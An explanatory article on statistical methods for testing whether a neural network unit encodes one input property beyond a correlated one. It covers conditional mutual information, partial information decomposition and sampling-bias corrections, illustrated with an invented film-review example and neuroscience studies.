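# Testing whether a neural network unit encodes a variable beyond a correlated feature

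## The problem of correlated features

Neural networks, in both brains and computers, consist of many simple units whose activity changes with the input. Neuroscientists and researchers who study the insides of AI models both try to find out what a given unit responds to. They usually present many inputs, record the unit's activity on each, and look for a property of the input that rises and falls with that activity.

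Properties of natural inputs rarely vary independently. Unhappy reviews contain more words like "not" and "never" than happy ones, so a unit that responds only to unhappiness will usually also be active when those words appear. Anyone who looks only at the words will conclude that the unit detects negation. To rule that out, a researcher has to test whether the unit's activity carries any information about negation beyond what unhappiness accounts for. Most of the statistical methods for doing this come from research on brain recordings.

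A *unit* is one element of a network that a researcher tests, and its *activation* is the single number it yields for each input. In a brain, the unit may be a neuron or a recording site. In an artificial network, it may be a neuron, a channel, or an element of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that represents the first network's activations as a long list of mostly zero values. Researchers use such terms loosely; *Position* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably. Below, "unit" always means something inside the network, and "correlated feature" and "candidate variable" always mean properties of the input.

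### An invented example

In this invented example, a language model processes 1,000 film reviews, half of them negative. A records whether a review is negative, B whether it contains a negation word, and R whether a particular unit in the model is on or off. B agrees with A in 90% of reviews, so most negative reviews contain a negation word and most of the others don't. R also agrees with A in 90% of reviews. Among reviews with the same sentiment, the unit is on equally often with and without a negation word.

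| Kind of review | Reviews | Unit on |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, with a negation word | 450 | 405 |
| Negative, without one | 50 | 45 |
| Not negative, with a negation word | 50 | 5 |
| Not negative, without one | 450 | 45 |

The unit follows sentiment. It is on in 90% of negative reviews and 10% of the others, whether or not they contain a negation word. A researcher who suspects that the unit detects negation (B is the candidate variable) and adds up the rows will find it on in 410 of the 500 reviews with a negation word (82%) and 90 of the 500 without (18%). This difference could be mistaken for evidence that the unit detects negation, but it arises because negation words are more common in negative reviews.

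### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory put numbers on this. The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

where p(r) is the share of inputs on which R takes the value r. The unit of entropy is the bit. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of bits as the average number of yes/no questions one needs to ask to learn the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. So does R, since the unit is on in exactly 500 of the 1,000 reviews.

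*Mutual information* is the average amount by which that uncertainty falls when one learns the value of another variable. Suppose someone reveals that a review is negative. The unit is then on with probability 0.9, and the entropy that remains is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

By symmetry, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about R also remain for a review that is not negative. So I(R;A), the mutual information between R and A, is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A and B also share 0.531 bits, because they too agree in 90% of reviews. For negation words, the same calculation with 0.82 and 0.18 in place of 0.9 and 0.1 leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty, so I(R;B) = 0.320 bits.

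An equivalent formula works directly on the shares of reviews in which each pair of values occurs:

I(R;B) = Σ p(r,b) log₂ [ p(r,b) / ( p(r) p(b) ) ]

If R and B are independent, then p(r,b) equals p(r) times p(b), so every logarithm in the sum is zero and the mutual information is zero. Any dependence makes it positive. This is the main reason to prefer mutual information to an ordinary correlation coefficient, which detects only the linear part of a relationship. Timme and Lapish simulated two nonlinear relationships that mutual information detected but a correlation coefficient did not.

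Because of that generality, the number carries little detail. It has no sign, so a unit that switched *off* for negative reviews with the same reliability would have exactly the same 0.531 and 0.320 bits. Its size also means little without the entropy next to it. R has 1 bit of entropy, so B removes about a third of the uncertainty about R, which is a lot. If the entropy were 5 bits, 0.320 bits would be much less impressive.

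The figure of 0.320 bits is correct. Someone who could see only this unit could guess whether a review contains a negation word and be right 82% of the time. The researcher's mistake is to conclude that the unit responds to B because it carries information about B.

### Why a strong relationship with B settles nothing

A second unit could ignore sentiment and agree with B in 82% of reviews. It would also be on in 410 of the 500 reviews with a negation word and in 90 of the 500 without. Unlike the first unit, it responds to negation, but the two units have identical counts against B. Every statistic computed from R and B alone is therefore the same for both: the correlation is 0.64, the best guess of B from R is right 82% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.320 bits. Neither more data nor a better measure of the relationship between R and B would distinguish the two units.

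Measuring A as well and comparing the strengths of the two relationships does not show whether A matters at fixed B. The first unit has 0.531 bits of information about sentiment and 0.320 about negation, so its relationship with sentiment is stronger. Now consider a third unit that is on in 410 of the 450 negative reviews with a negation word and 40 of the 50 without one. Among the other reviews, it is on in none of the 50 with a negation word and 50 of the 450 without one. Its totals against A and against B match the first unit's, so both information values are the same. But for this unit, negation words do matter at fixed sentiment. They raise its rate from 80% to 91% in negative reviews and lower it from 11% to zero in the rest. Detecting this effect requires analyzing the unit, A and B together.

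Much of the work on artificial networks has relied on *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A probe's accuracy has the same weakness as the 82% above. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) give the example of a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so the probe may be predicting the category from the word's identity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the same point with word frequency, which also correlates with grammatical category.

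Shen and colleagues' 85% is hypothetical, but the failure occurs in practice. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes meant to detect from a language model's embeddings whether a statement is true. The probes did badly on negated statements, even after training on the un-negated versions and on other negated examples. Levinstein and Herrmann thought it likely that the probes had learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training sets but not in slightly more general ones. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes for concepts often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

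*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus among researchers who use probes that probe accuracy means something only relative to a control that the researcher has declared. The choice of control matters, though. Hewitt and Liang's well-known control tests how well the probe can learn randomised labels, which guards against a probe so flexible that it can learn anything. The sentiment unit would pass this test easily, because a probe that reads only this unit would score about 50% on random labels and 82% on negation words, but it would still be false to conclude that the unit detects negation.

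The usual significance tests don't help either. Mutual information estimated from finite data is almost never exactly zero, even for unrelated variables, so a researcher needs to know what values chance alone would produce. The *null distribution* is the spread of values that a statistic takes when the hypothesis of no effect is true. One common way to estimate it is to shuffle the values of B randomly among the reviews, which destroys any link with R, then recompute the information, and repeat many times. The *p-value* is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a value at least as large as the real one. Researchers estimate the p-value as the share of shuffles that reach the real value. In one of Timme and Lapish's simulations, 100 observations of two unrelated variables gave a positive information value, but it was well within the spread of 10,000 shuffled values, so the p-value was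 high and gave no reason to think the variables were related.

If the researcher shuffles the 1,000 invented reviews in the same way, nearly every shuffle will give less than 0.01 bits, compared with the real value of 0.320 bits. With 10,000 shuffles, the researcher can correctly report p < 0.0001, but this is evidence only against the hypothesis that R and B are independent. R and B depend on each other through A, which was to be expected without a test, and collecting more reviews would only make the p-value smaller. The researcher wants to reject a different hypothesis, that any relationship between R and B, however strong, runs entirely through A.

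### Natural movies and free behaviour

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began to study brains under lifelike conditions. In a classical vision experiment, the experimenter shows bars or gratings and can change the contrast while keeping the orientation fixed, so the two features are not correlated. The experimenter has no such control over a rat wandering in search of food. In *On the directional firing properties of hippocampal place cells*, Muller, Bostock and colleagues (1994) tracked the position and head direction of rats chasing food pellets in a cylinder. They recorded place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and found that the firing rate of most of these cells also varied significantly with head direction.

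Muller and colleagues showed that they could account quantitatively for place cells' apparent preference for certain directions by assuming that the cells respond only to location. A rat next to a wall mostly faces along it, so a cell that fires only near that stretch of wall will seem to prefer the directions the rat faces there. Burgess, Cacucci and colleagues (2005), in *Characterizing multiple independent behavioral correlates of cell firing in freely moving animals*, attributed the general difficulty to the uneven way freely moving animals sample behavioural states.

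*Partial cross-correlation analysis resolves ambiguity in the encoding of multiple movement features* points out that features of a movement may depend on each other at different moments as well as at the same one. Activity related to one feature now can therefore correlate with the value of another feature a little later.

Better tracking software has made the problem more common because it can now extract dozens or hundreds of behavioural variables from a video, many of which overlap. Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) presented *INTENSE*, a tool for screening neurons against many such variables, and found that speed, rest, walking and running were significantly related to one another in 92–100% of their recording sessions with mice.

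Ince, Mazzoni and colleagues (2011), in *A novel test to determine the significance of neural selectivity*, treated correlated features as a statistical testing problem. When the viewer or the camera moves abruptly, objects appear and disappear, and many visual features change together. They showed clips from *The Last Samurai* and a *Star Wars* film to three anaesthetised macaques and measured the strength of fast electrical oscillations at 55 sites in the primary visual cortex. For each site, they computed three features of the small patch of screen it responds to: spatial contrast, frame-to-frame change, and orientation.

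All 55 sites carried significant information about all three features (p < 0.001). But the features were significantly related to each other in 62–73% of the patches, depending on the pair, and on average they shared more information with each other than with the brain signal. A site might therefore respond to contrast alone and still pass all three tests. Ince and colleagues concluded that the single-feature results were not enough, so they tested the conditional mutual information, which is the information that the response and one feature share once the value of a second feature is known.

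Ince and colleagues argue that natural stimuli are likely to engage patterns of cortical activity that simple stimuli such as gratings do not, so an experiment with simple stimuli may miss what the cells do in ordinary life. Language model researchers can separate correlated features more freely, for example by writing many positive reviews full of "not" and "never". Still, a unit may behave differently on unusual text than on the text the model usually receives, and some pairs of variables are so closely correlated that hardly any sensible input separates them.

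So a researcher often has to work with the correlations as they are. The researcher first chooses a quantity that is zero for the sentiment unit and positive for the other two. They then estimate it from limited data, which tends to inflate information values, and compare the estimate with a null distribution that preserves the links between A and B and between A and R. These steps assume that the recorded A captures the feature it stands for, so the researcher needs to check that too. The procedure then has to scale, because a network has many units and inputs have many correlated features. The last step is to interpret a positive result, and in particular to ask whether the network uses the information.

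## Conditional mutual information as the quantity to test

I(R;B) is the same for all three units in the film-review example because it pools reviews of both sentiments. To tell the units apart, a researcher can sort the reviews by sentiment, measure the information between R and B within each group, and average the results. A group of inputs that share one value of A is a *stratum*, and the average is the *conditional mutual information*, or CMI:

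I(R;B|A) = Σ p(a) Σ p(r,b|a) log₂ [ p(r,b|a) / ( p(r|a) p(b|a) ) ]

The inner sum is the ordinary mutual information between R and B in one stratum, and the weight p(a) is the share of inputs in that stratum.

For the sentiment unit, every logarithm is zero. Of the 500 negative reviews, 90% contain a negation word and the unit is on in 90%. If these two events were independent, both would occur in 81% of the negative reviews, or 405, which matches the actual count. The other counts also match what independence predicts, so I(R;B|A) = 0.

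The "negation unit", which ignores sentiment, is on in 82% of reviews with a negation word and 18% of those without, in both strata. Its CMI is 0.122 bits. The "mixed unit", which responds to both properties, carries 0.007 bits of information about negation in negative reviews and 0.016 in the rest, for an average of 0.012.

CMI is also a difference between two uncertainties. Someone who knows A still has H(R|A) bits of uncertainty about R, and someone who knows both A and B has H(R|A,B). The gap between them is the CMI:

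I(R;B|A) = H(R|A) − H(R|A,B) = I(R;A,B) − I(R;A)

where I(R;A,B) is the information between R and the pair of features. Ince and colleagues put this in terms of prediction: CMI is positive if knowing both features allows a better prediction of the response than knowing A alone.

| Unit | I(R;A) | I(R;B) | I(R;A,B) | I(R;B\|A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment unit | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Negation unit | 0.198 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.122 |
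| Mixed unit | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.543 | 0.012 |

The negation unit responds only to negation, yet its CMI is much smaller than its 0.320 bits of ordinary information. This is because a review's sentiment (A) predicts whether it contains a negation word (B) with 90% accuracy. Once sentiment is known, only 0.469 bits of uncertainty about B remain, and CMI can't exceed that. If sentiment and negation agreed in 99% of reviews, the same unit would have a CMI of 0.014 bits, about the same as the mixed unit has at 90% agreement. So a small CMI may come from a weak response to B, or from a strong response to B when B hardly varies at fixed A.

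### What a value of zero means

Any dependence between R and B within a stratum makes the CMI positive, so it is zero only if they are independent in every stratum that occurs. In that case p(r|a,b) = p(r|a), and the joint distribution of all three variables splits into three factors:

p(a,b,r) = p(b) p(a|b) p(r|a)

One could generate such data by drawing B, then A with probabilities that depend on B, then R with probabilities that depend on A alone. Ince and colleagues say that B then affects the response only through its correlation with A, and that B has a genuine effect beyond this correlation if and only if CMI is positive.

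"Affecting" has only a statistical meaning here. Since p(b) p(a|b) equals p(a) p(b|a), the same formula also describes a world in which A causes both B and R, so a CMI of zero is consistent with either explanation. The one in which A is the cause is more natural for the reviews, where a writer's unhappiness leads to words like "not".

Effects in different strata can cancel in a linear regression but not in the CMI, because each stratum contributes zero or more to it. For example, negation words raise the mixed unit's rate by 11 percentage points in negative reviews and lower it by 11 points in the rest. A regression of R on A and B without an interaction term would give negation a coefficient of exactly zero, as it would for the sentiment unit. Partial correlation, the linear counterpart of CMI, would also be zero for both units.

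The weights make the size of the CMI depend on the mix of inputs. Suppose a unit detects negation perfectly, but only in a kind of review that makes up 1% of the data. Its CMI would be at most 0.01 bits and would rise if the researcher collected more reviews of that kind.

### How the correlation between features enters

The formula for splitting up joint information also works with B in the place of R. It then gives two expressions for the information that A and R together have about B, depending on which comes first:

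I(A;B) + I(R;B|A) = I(R;B) + I(A;B|R)

Rearranging gives the CMI as a balance of three terms:

I(R;B|A) = I(R;B) + I(A;B|R) − I(A;B)

I(A;B|R) is the information that the two features share among inputs to which the unit responds in the same way. For the sentiment unit it is 0.211 bits, less than the 0.531 bits that sentiment and negation share overall, because the unit's state already provides most of the information about sentiment. The balance is 0.320 + 0.211 − 0.531 = 0.

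Only the last term, −I(A;B), can be negative. It is zero when the features are independent, so the CMI is then at least as large as I(R;B), and a positive I(R;B) is enough to show that R depends on B at fixed A. An experimenter who can vary contrast and orientation independently therefore doesn't need a conditional test.

When the features are correlated, the CMI is still at least I(R;B) − I(A;B). From this bound, Ince and colleagues derive the rule of thumb that the response carries genuine information about each feature if the features share much less information with each other than each shares with the response. The rule is no use for the reviews, where the bound is negative (0.320 − 0.531), or for Ince and colleagues' own recordings, where the features were too strongly related.

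Despite the minus sign, correlation between features can increase as well as reduce the information a unit carries about them jointly. For example, a unit might be on only when two binary features are both present, with each feature present in half of the inputs. If the features are independent, the unit is on a quarter of the time and I(R;A,B) is 0.811 bits. If they agree in 90% of inputs, it is on 45% of the time and the joint information rises to 0.993 bits. For a unit that is on only when the features differ, the same increase in correlation lowers the joint information from 1 bit to 0.469. In the macaque recordings, Ince and colleagues found that correlations between the visual features increased the total information that the signal carried about the film.

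The difference I(R;B|A) − I(R;B) is the *interaction information*. By the balance formula it equals I(A;B|R) − I(A;B). It also equals I(R;A,B) − I(R;A) − I(R;B), so it doesn't matter which feature is called A. It is positive when the two features together give more information about R than the sum of what each gives alone, and negative when they give less because their information overlaps. For the sentiment unit it is −0.320 bits, because negation gives no information about the unit beyond what sentiment already gives. Some authors reverse the sign and call the result co-information, so readers have to check which convention a published value follows.

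### Redundant, unique and synergistic parts

The interaction information can be zero even when two features share information about a unit's activation R and provide more in combination. For example, suppose the unit has four activation levels that record two independent bits. Either feature alone reveals the first bit, but both are needed to determine the second. Each feature then provides 1 bit of information about R, and the pair provides 2. The 1 bit that the features share cancels the 1 bit that only the pair provides, so the interaction information is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

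*Partial information decomposition*, or PID, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, is an attempt to measure these parts separately. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate them with letters. Two copies of the same letter are redundant. An encrypted letter and a letter that explains the code are synergistic, because neither gives away the message alone. The method divides the information that two *sources* have about a *target* into four parts. Neuroscientists usually take a stimulus as the target and two neurons as the sources. For the problem of correlated features, the target is the unit R and the sources are A and B:

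- *redundant* information (Red), available from either feature
- *unique* information of A (Unq_A), available from A but not from B
- *unique* information of B (Unq_B), available from B but not from A
- *synergistic* information (Syn), available only from both together

Three equations link these parts to quantities that a researcher can calculate directly:

I(R;A,B) = Red + Unq_A + Unq_B + Syn

I(R;A) = Red + Unq_A

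I(R;B) = Red + Unq_B

The three equations have four unknowns. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* that fixing any one part determines the other three. Ordinary information theory doesn't provide a fourth equation, so the decomposition needs an added definition of redundancy, uniqueness or synergy.

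Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the result that matters most for testing:

I(R;B|A) = Unq_B + Syn

This holds under every definition that satisfies the three equations. The same equations imply that the interaction information is Syn − Red. A test of CMI therefore detects two kinds of dependence on B but can't separate them.

If no part is negative, the equations are sometimes enough to determine every part. The sentiment unit has a CMI of zero, so Unq_B and Syn must both be zero, Red is 0.320 bits and Unq_A is 0.211 bits. For the negation unit, I(R;A|B) is zero, so Unq_A and Syn are zero, Red is 0.198 bits and Unq_B is 0.122 bits. The equations don't determine how the mixed unit's 0.012 bits divide, so they could be unique, synergistic or some of each.

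### Rival definitions

The most widely used answer comes from Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) in *Quantifying unique information*, and is called BROJA after their initials. They started with a decision problem in which two people bet on the state of R, one seeing only B and the other only A. B has unique information if there is at least one betting game in which the person who sees B can expect to win more. Whether such a game exists depends only on how R relates to each feature separately, so Bertschinger and colleagues proposed that the *amount* of unique information should also depend only on those two relationships.

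To calculate it, one considers every joint distribution q of R, A and B that has the same distribution of R with A, and of R with B, as the real data. The relationship between A and B is free to change. One then looks for the q with the least joint information:

Union = min over q of I_q(R;A,B)

Syn = I(R;A,B) − Union

Unq_B = min over q of I_q(R;B|A)

The same q solves both minimisations, and the problem is convex, so a numerical search can't get stuck in a false minimum. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) describes the union as the least information that any two sources with those pairwise relationships can have about the target. Any information the real pair has about the target above that minimum counts as synergy.

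The mixed unit's minimum joint information can be found without a search. The sentiment unit has the same counts against A and against B as the mixed unit, so its distribution is one of the candidates, and its joint information is 0.531 bits. No candidate can have less, because I(R;A) alone is 0.531 bits. Under BROJA, the mixed unit therefore has 0.012 bits of synergy and no unique information about negation. Someone betting on this unit's response could always do at least as well knowing the sentiment as knowing whether a negation word is present.

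Williams and Beer's original definition, I_min, looks at each value r of the target in turn. It compares how informative A and B are about that value, takes the smaller amount, and averages:

Red = Σ p(r) min { i(r;A), i(r;B) }, where i(r;A) = Σ p(a|r) log₂ [ p(r|a) / p(r) ]

The even cruder *minimum mutual information* (MMI) definition sets Red to the smaller of I(R;A) and I(R;B). Since no part may be negative, redundancy can't exceed either value, so MMI gives the largest redundancy the equations allow. *Continuity and Additivity Properties of Information Decompositions* (2022) repeats a common criticism of I_min, that it conflates "the same amount of information" with "the same information", and describes MMI as worse in this respect.

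The standard counterexample is a unit whose four activation levels record the values of two independent fair bits, A and B. Each feature has 1 bit of information about the unit, and we would expect no redundancy because the features are unrelated. BROJA gives no redundancy, with 1 bit unique to A and 1 bit unique to B. I_min and MMI both give 1 bit of redundancy, which forces 1 bit of synergy and leaves nothing unique. The CMI is 1 bit under any definition, but it is all unique under BROJA and all synergistic under I_min and MMI. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) reports a similar disagreement in simulated data, where I_min divided information between redundancy and synergy and BROJA counted the same information as purely unique.

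According to Liardi and colleagues, some critics think that BROJA overstates redundancy by inflating the correlation between the sources, and that betting games of this kind are too narrow a basis for a definition. BROJA also works only for two sources, and it can give odd results for a single unit when the variables are continuous. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) cites a 2015 proof by Barrett that BROJA coincides with MMI when all the variables are jointly Gaussian and the target is a single number. In that case, the less informative source never has any unique information. For example, if a unit computes A + 0.9B plus noise, where A, B and the noise are independent Gaussians with the same variance, its CMI with B is large, at 0.428 bits. BROJA counts all of this as synergy and none as unique to B, even though B contributes directly to the sum, because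 A is slightly more informative on its own.

Researchers are unlikely to agree on one definition of partial information decomposition (PID). Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus, and some of the proposed requirements contradict each other. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three properties natural in ordinary information theory can't all hold in a PID: no part is negative, information about a two-part target splits by a chain rule, and relabelling values changes nothing. Some researchers accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation.

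CMI is a safer choice than PID for testing whether a unit depends on B at fixed A, because it needs no disputed definition. Requiring positive *unique* information would also exclude both the mixed unit and the unit that adds A and 0.9B. Once a dependence has been found, PID is useful for asking what kind it is. Anyone reading a claim about unique information or synergy should check which definition it uses and how the researchers corrected for limited data, because limited data inflates synergy far more than redundancy.

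### A unit that computes XOR

The exclusive or (XOR) of two binary variables is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let the unit's state be R = A XOR B. The unit is on for half of the inputs with B = 1 and half of those with B = 0, so I(R;B) = 0. By symmetry, I(R;A) = 0. But at fixed A, R determines B, because R equals B when A = 0 and is its opposite when A = 1. Hence I(R;B|A) = 1 bit. The balance formula gives the same answer, with I(R;B) = 0, I(A;B|R) = 1 and I(A;B) = 0. Neither feature alone has any information about R, so in any PID without negative parts, the redundant and unique parts are zero and the whole bit is synergy.

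A researcher who ran conditional tests only on units with significant I(R;B) would miss this unit. This screening can also miss an XOR unit when the features are correlated. In the film reviews, where A and B agree 90% of the time, an XOR unit would be on in 10% of reviews with a negation word and 10% of those without, so I(R;B) would still be zero. The CMI would be 0.469 bits, the maximum possible for these features.

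Such a unit encodes B by the criterion of Ince and colleagues, since its CMI is positive. There is a good case for this reading, because changing B while holding A fixed always flips the unit, and any later part of the network that receives both A and R could recover B exactly.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, come to the opposite conclusion. They agree about the numbers, including the full bit at fixed A, but they hold that the unit can't represent either feature, because its response to each depends entirely on the other. In their view it represents a third variable, A XOR B. Given that variable, neither A nor B adds any information about the unit. On this reading, saying that the unit encodes negation names only one of the two features that determine its response.

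The disagreement is about the meaning of "encode", so more data wouldn't resolve it. The result of the conditional test depends heavily on the choice of conditioning variable. The XOR unit carries 1 bit of information about B beyond A, but zero bits beyond A XOR B. Below, "encodes B beyond A" means only that I(R;B|A) is greater than zero on the stated distribution of inputs, a condition the XOR unit meets.

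### Stricter definitions of encoding

Pohl and colleagues break representation down into several properties, three of which they define with information theory. *Sensitivity* to B is I(R;B)/H(B), the share of the uncertainty about B that the unit removes. *Specificity* to B is I(R;B)/H(R), the share of the unit's own variability that B accounts for. A unit can be highly sensitive and not very specific, for instance if it has many activation levels that reveal B perfectly but also vary for other reasons. *Invariance* to A is

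1 − I(R;A|B) / H(R|B)

and equals 1 if A makes no difference to the unit at fixed B. An invariant unit may still correlate with A, so long as B accounts for the correlation.

Sensitivity and specificity also have conditional versions, which divide I(R;B|A) by H(B|A) or H(R|A). Pohl and colleagues introduce them to rule out a response to B that comes from a correlated feature. These versions also correct for the ceiling on CMI. The negation unit's 0.122 bits are 26% of the 0.469 bits available. In the variant where the features agree in 99% of reviews, its 0.014 bits would be about 17% of the 0.081 bits available.

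In *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) list definitions of encoding from loosest to strictest. Under the loosest, an encoding is any set of distributions of activity, one for each value of the variable. They used this definition to study whether neurons in the mouse prefrontal cortex encode location differently when the mouse has a task to do. A stricter definition requires the distributions to differ, and a still stricter one requires them to separate the different values. The strictest is *exclusive encoding*, which requires B to be a *Markov blanket* for the unit, so once B is known, no other variable on the researcher's list gives any further information about R. If the list contains only A and B, the condition is I(R;A|B) = 0.

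The table applies these definitions to the film-review units and to an XOR unit on the same reviews. It leaves out specificity, which equals sensitivity for the first three units and for the XOR unit, where both are zero.

| Definition | Question it answers | Sentiment unit | Negation unit | Mixed unit | XOR unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to B | How much of B can one read from the unit alone? | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
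| Conditional sensitivity to B | How much of what A leaves open about B can one read from it? | 0 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Invariance to A | Does A make no difference at fixed B? | 0.69 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Exclusive encoding of B | Is B all one needs to know, among the listed variables? | No | Yes | No | No |

The CMI I(R;B|A) is easy to confuse with exclusive encoding of B because the two condition on different variables. A unit that encodes only sentiment (A) has I(R;B|A) = 0, so rejecting that equality shows that the unit does not encode sentiment alone. To claim that the unit encodes only negation (B), a researcher also needs to show that I(R;A|B) = 0. Only the negation unit meets both requirements.

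Exclusive encoding and perfect invariance are also harder to support with data, because both require some information value to be exactly zero. A test can miss a dependence on A because it used too few inputs, and Pohl and colleagues warn that conclusions about invariance from such tests rest on a null finding. A unit that produces pure noise would meet the Markov blanket condition for every variable on the list, so a claim of exclusive encoding also needs evidence that I(R;B) is positive.

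## Estimating the information and correcting its bias

The information values for the film-review units are exact because the example specifies the true proportions. A researcher normally has only a sample, in which independent variables tend to look dependent. Suppose a unit is on at random half of the time, and a researcher records it for ten reviews with a negation word and ten without. The estimate of I(R;B) is zero only if the unit is on equally often in both groups, which has a probability of 18%. Otherwise, the estimate is positive. It can never be negative, so the errors don't cancel out, and the average estimate is about 0.04 bits instead of zero.

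The calculation used here inserts the observed frequencies directly into the formula. The result is called the *plug-in estimate*, and its systematic error is the *limited-sampling bias*. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, point out that averaging over many similar neurons doesn't reduce this bias, because the estimates all err in the same direction. Averaging over 10,000 units of a language model doesn't reduce it either.

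### The size of the bias

Plug-in estimates of entropy are too low on average, because a small sample doesn't show the full variety of the data. For a variable with n possible values and N samples, the shortfall is about (n − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. The bias of the mutual information follows from this. Let n_R, n_A and n_B be the numbers of bins into which the researcher sorts R, A and B, and write the information as a difference:

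I(R;B) = H(R) − H(R|B)

The estimate of H(R) is too low by (n_R − 1)/(2N ln 2). H(R|B) is a weighted average of n_B entropies, one for each value of B. Each comes from only N_b inputs and is too low by (n_R − 1)/(2N_b ln 2), but its weight is N_b/N, so N_b cancels. Every value of B therefore adds (n_R − 1)/(2N ln 2) to the shortfall, whether it is common or rare. Since H(R|B) has the larger shortfall and a minus sign, the information comes out too high:

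bias of I(R;B) ≈ (n_R − 1)(n_B − 1)/(2N ln 2)

The CMI averages such estimates over the strata of A, and the size of each stratum cancels in the same way:

bias of I(R;B|A) ≈ n_A(n_R − 1)(n_B − 1)/(2N ln 2)

| Bins for R, A, B | Inputs (N) | Bias of I(R;B) | Bias of I(R;B\|A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 100 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |
| 4, 8, 8 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.121 |
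| 4, 8, 8 | 25,500 | 0.0006 | 0.005 |

With 1,000 film reviews and yes/no variables, the bias is small even compared with the mixed unit's CMI of 0.012 bits, but with 100 reviews it exceeds that CMI. With four activation bins and eight bins for each feature, a unit that encodes only A will have an estimated CMI of around 0.12 bits at N = 1,000. The negation unit, which does respond to B, has about the same true CMI. The last row uses the bins and average sample size of the macaque recordings by Ince and colleagues.

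These formulas are the first term of a series in powers of 1/N. *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996) reports that the later terms either are negligible or, when N is very small, grow so fast that the series becomes meaningless. The formulas also assume that every combination of values can occur. If A and B are strongly correlated, some values of B never occur in some strata, and the true bias is lower than the formulas give.

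### Four corrections

Bias correction matters when estimating how much information a unit carries or when comparing units or datasets, but uncorrected values work better for a significance test.

The *Panzeri–Treves correction* calculates the first-order bias and subtracts it, but counts only the activation bins that are actually possible. Let r_ab be the number of bins in which the activation can fall when A = a and B = b, and r_a the number when A = a. The correction for the CMI is then

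[ Σ (r_ab − 1) − Σ (r_a − 1) ] / (2N ln 2)

where the first sum covers all combinations of a and b that occur, and the second covers the strata. If all four bins are possible for all 64 combinations, this is (192 − 24)/(2N ln 2), the same as before.

The correction depends on the number of bins that activations can occupy, which is hard to determine from a few inputs. Suppose five inputs share a combination of feature values and their activations occupy three of the four bins. The fourth bin may be impossible for this combination or just rare. Counting only the occupied bins makes the correction too small if the fourth is possible, and counting all four makes it too large if the fourth is impossible. Panzeri and Treves use a Bayesian procedure to estimate the number of possible bins. It searches for the number at which the expected count of occupied bins matches the observed count.

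This correction adds little variance. If every bin is occupied, it subtracts a constant and adds none at all.

*Quadratic extrapolation* estimates the bias from the way the estimate changes with sample size. It assumes that

I_plug-in(N) = I_true + a/N + b/N²

with unknown a and b. The researcher calculates the information from all the data, from two random halves and from four random quarters, then averages the halves and averages the quarters. This gives three values for three unknowns, and the solution is

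I_true ≈ ( 8 I_N − 6 I_N/2 + I_N/4 ) / 3

where the subscripts give the sample size. No counting of bins is needed, but the formula multiplies the full-data estimate by 8/3 and subtracts twice the estimate from the halves, so it also magnifies random error. In simulations by Ince and colleagues, quadratic extrapolation made real effects harder to detect, while the Panzeri–Treves correction didn't. The quarters can also be too small. With four, eight and eight bins there are 256 possible combinations of R, A and B, and a quarter of 1,000 inputs is fewer than one input per combination.

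In *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP, EEG*, Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009) simulated brain signals with 36 possible responses to 102 film scenes to compare how much data these methods need. The plug-in estimate needed about 100 trials per scene for each possible response to be essentially unbiased. Either correction reduced that to about three. If the same ratios held for the 256 combinations above, the researcher would need about 25,600 inputs without a correction and about 770 with one. Correlated features require more inputs because they leave some combinations with very few.

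A third method is to *subtract the shuffle mean*, the average information estimated over many shuffles of B, from the real estimate. For the CMI, B has to be shuffled within each stratum of A. The true information in shuffled data is zero, so the shuffle mean is pure bias. The method assumes that the real data have the same bias, which is often false.

For instance, if a unit copies a yes/no variable B exactly, the plug-in estimate of I(R;B) equals the plug-in estimate of H(R), which is too low by 1/(2N ln 2). In the shuffled data, the unit can be on or off for either value of B, and the estimate of I(R;B) is too high by the same amount. Subtracting the shuffle mean therefore doubles the error. The Panzeri–Treves formula gives the correct sign for the bias here because it counts only one possible state of the unit for each value of B.

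In the simulation by Magri and colleagues, subtracting the shuffle mean from the plug-in estimate severely underestimated the information. Using shuffled data was far more effective when they first applied one of the other two corrections and then used the shuffles to remove the remaining bias. The average of many shuffles also has little random error, and more shuffles reduce it further.

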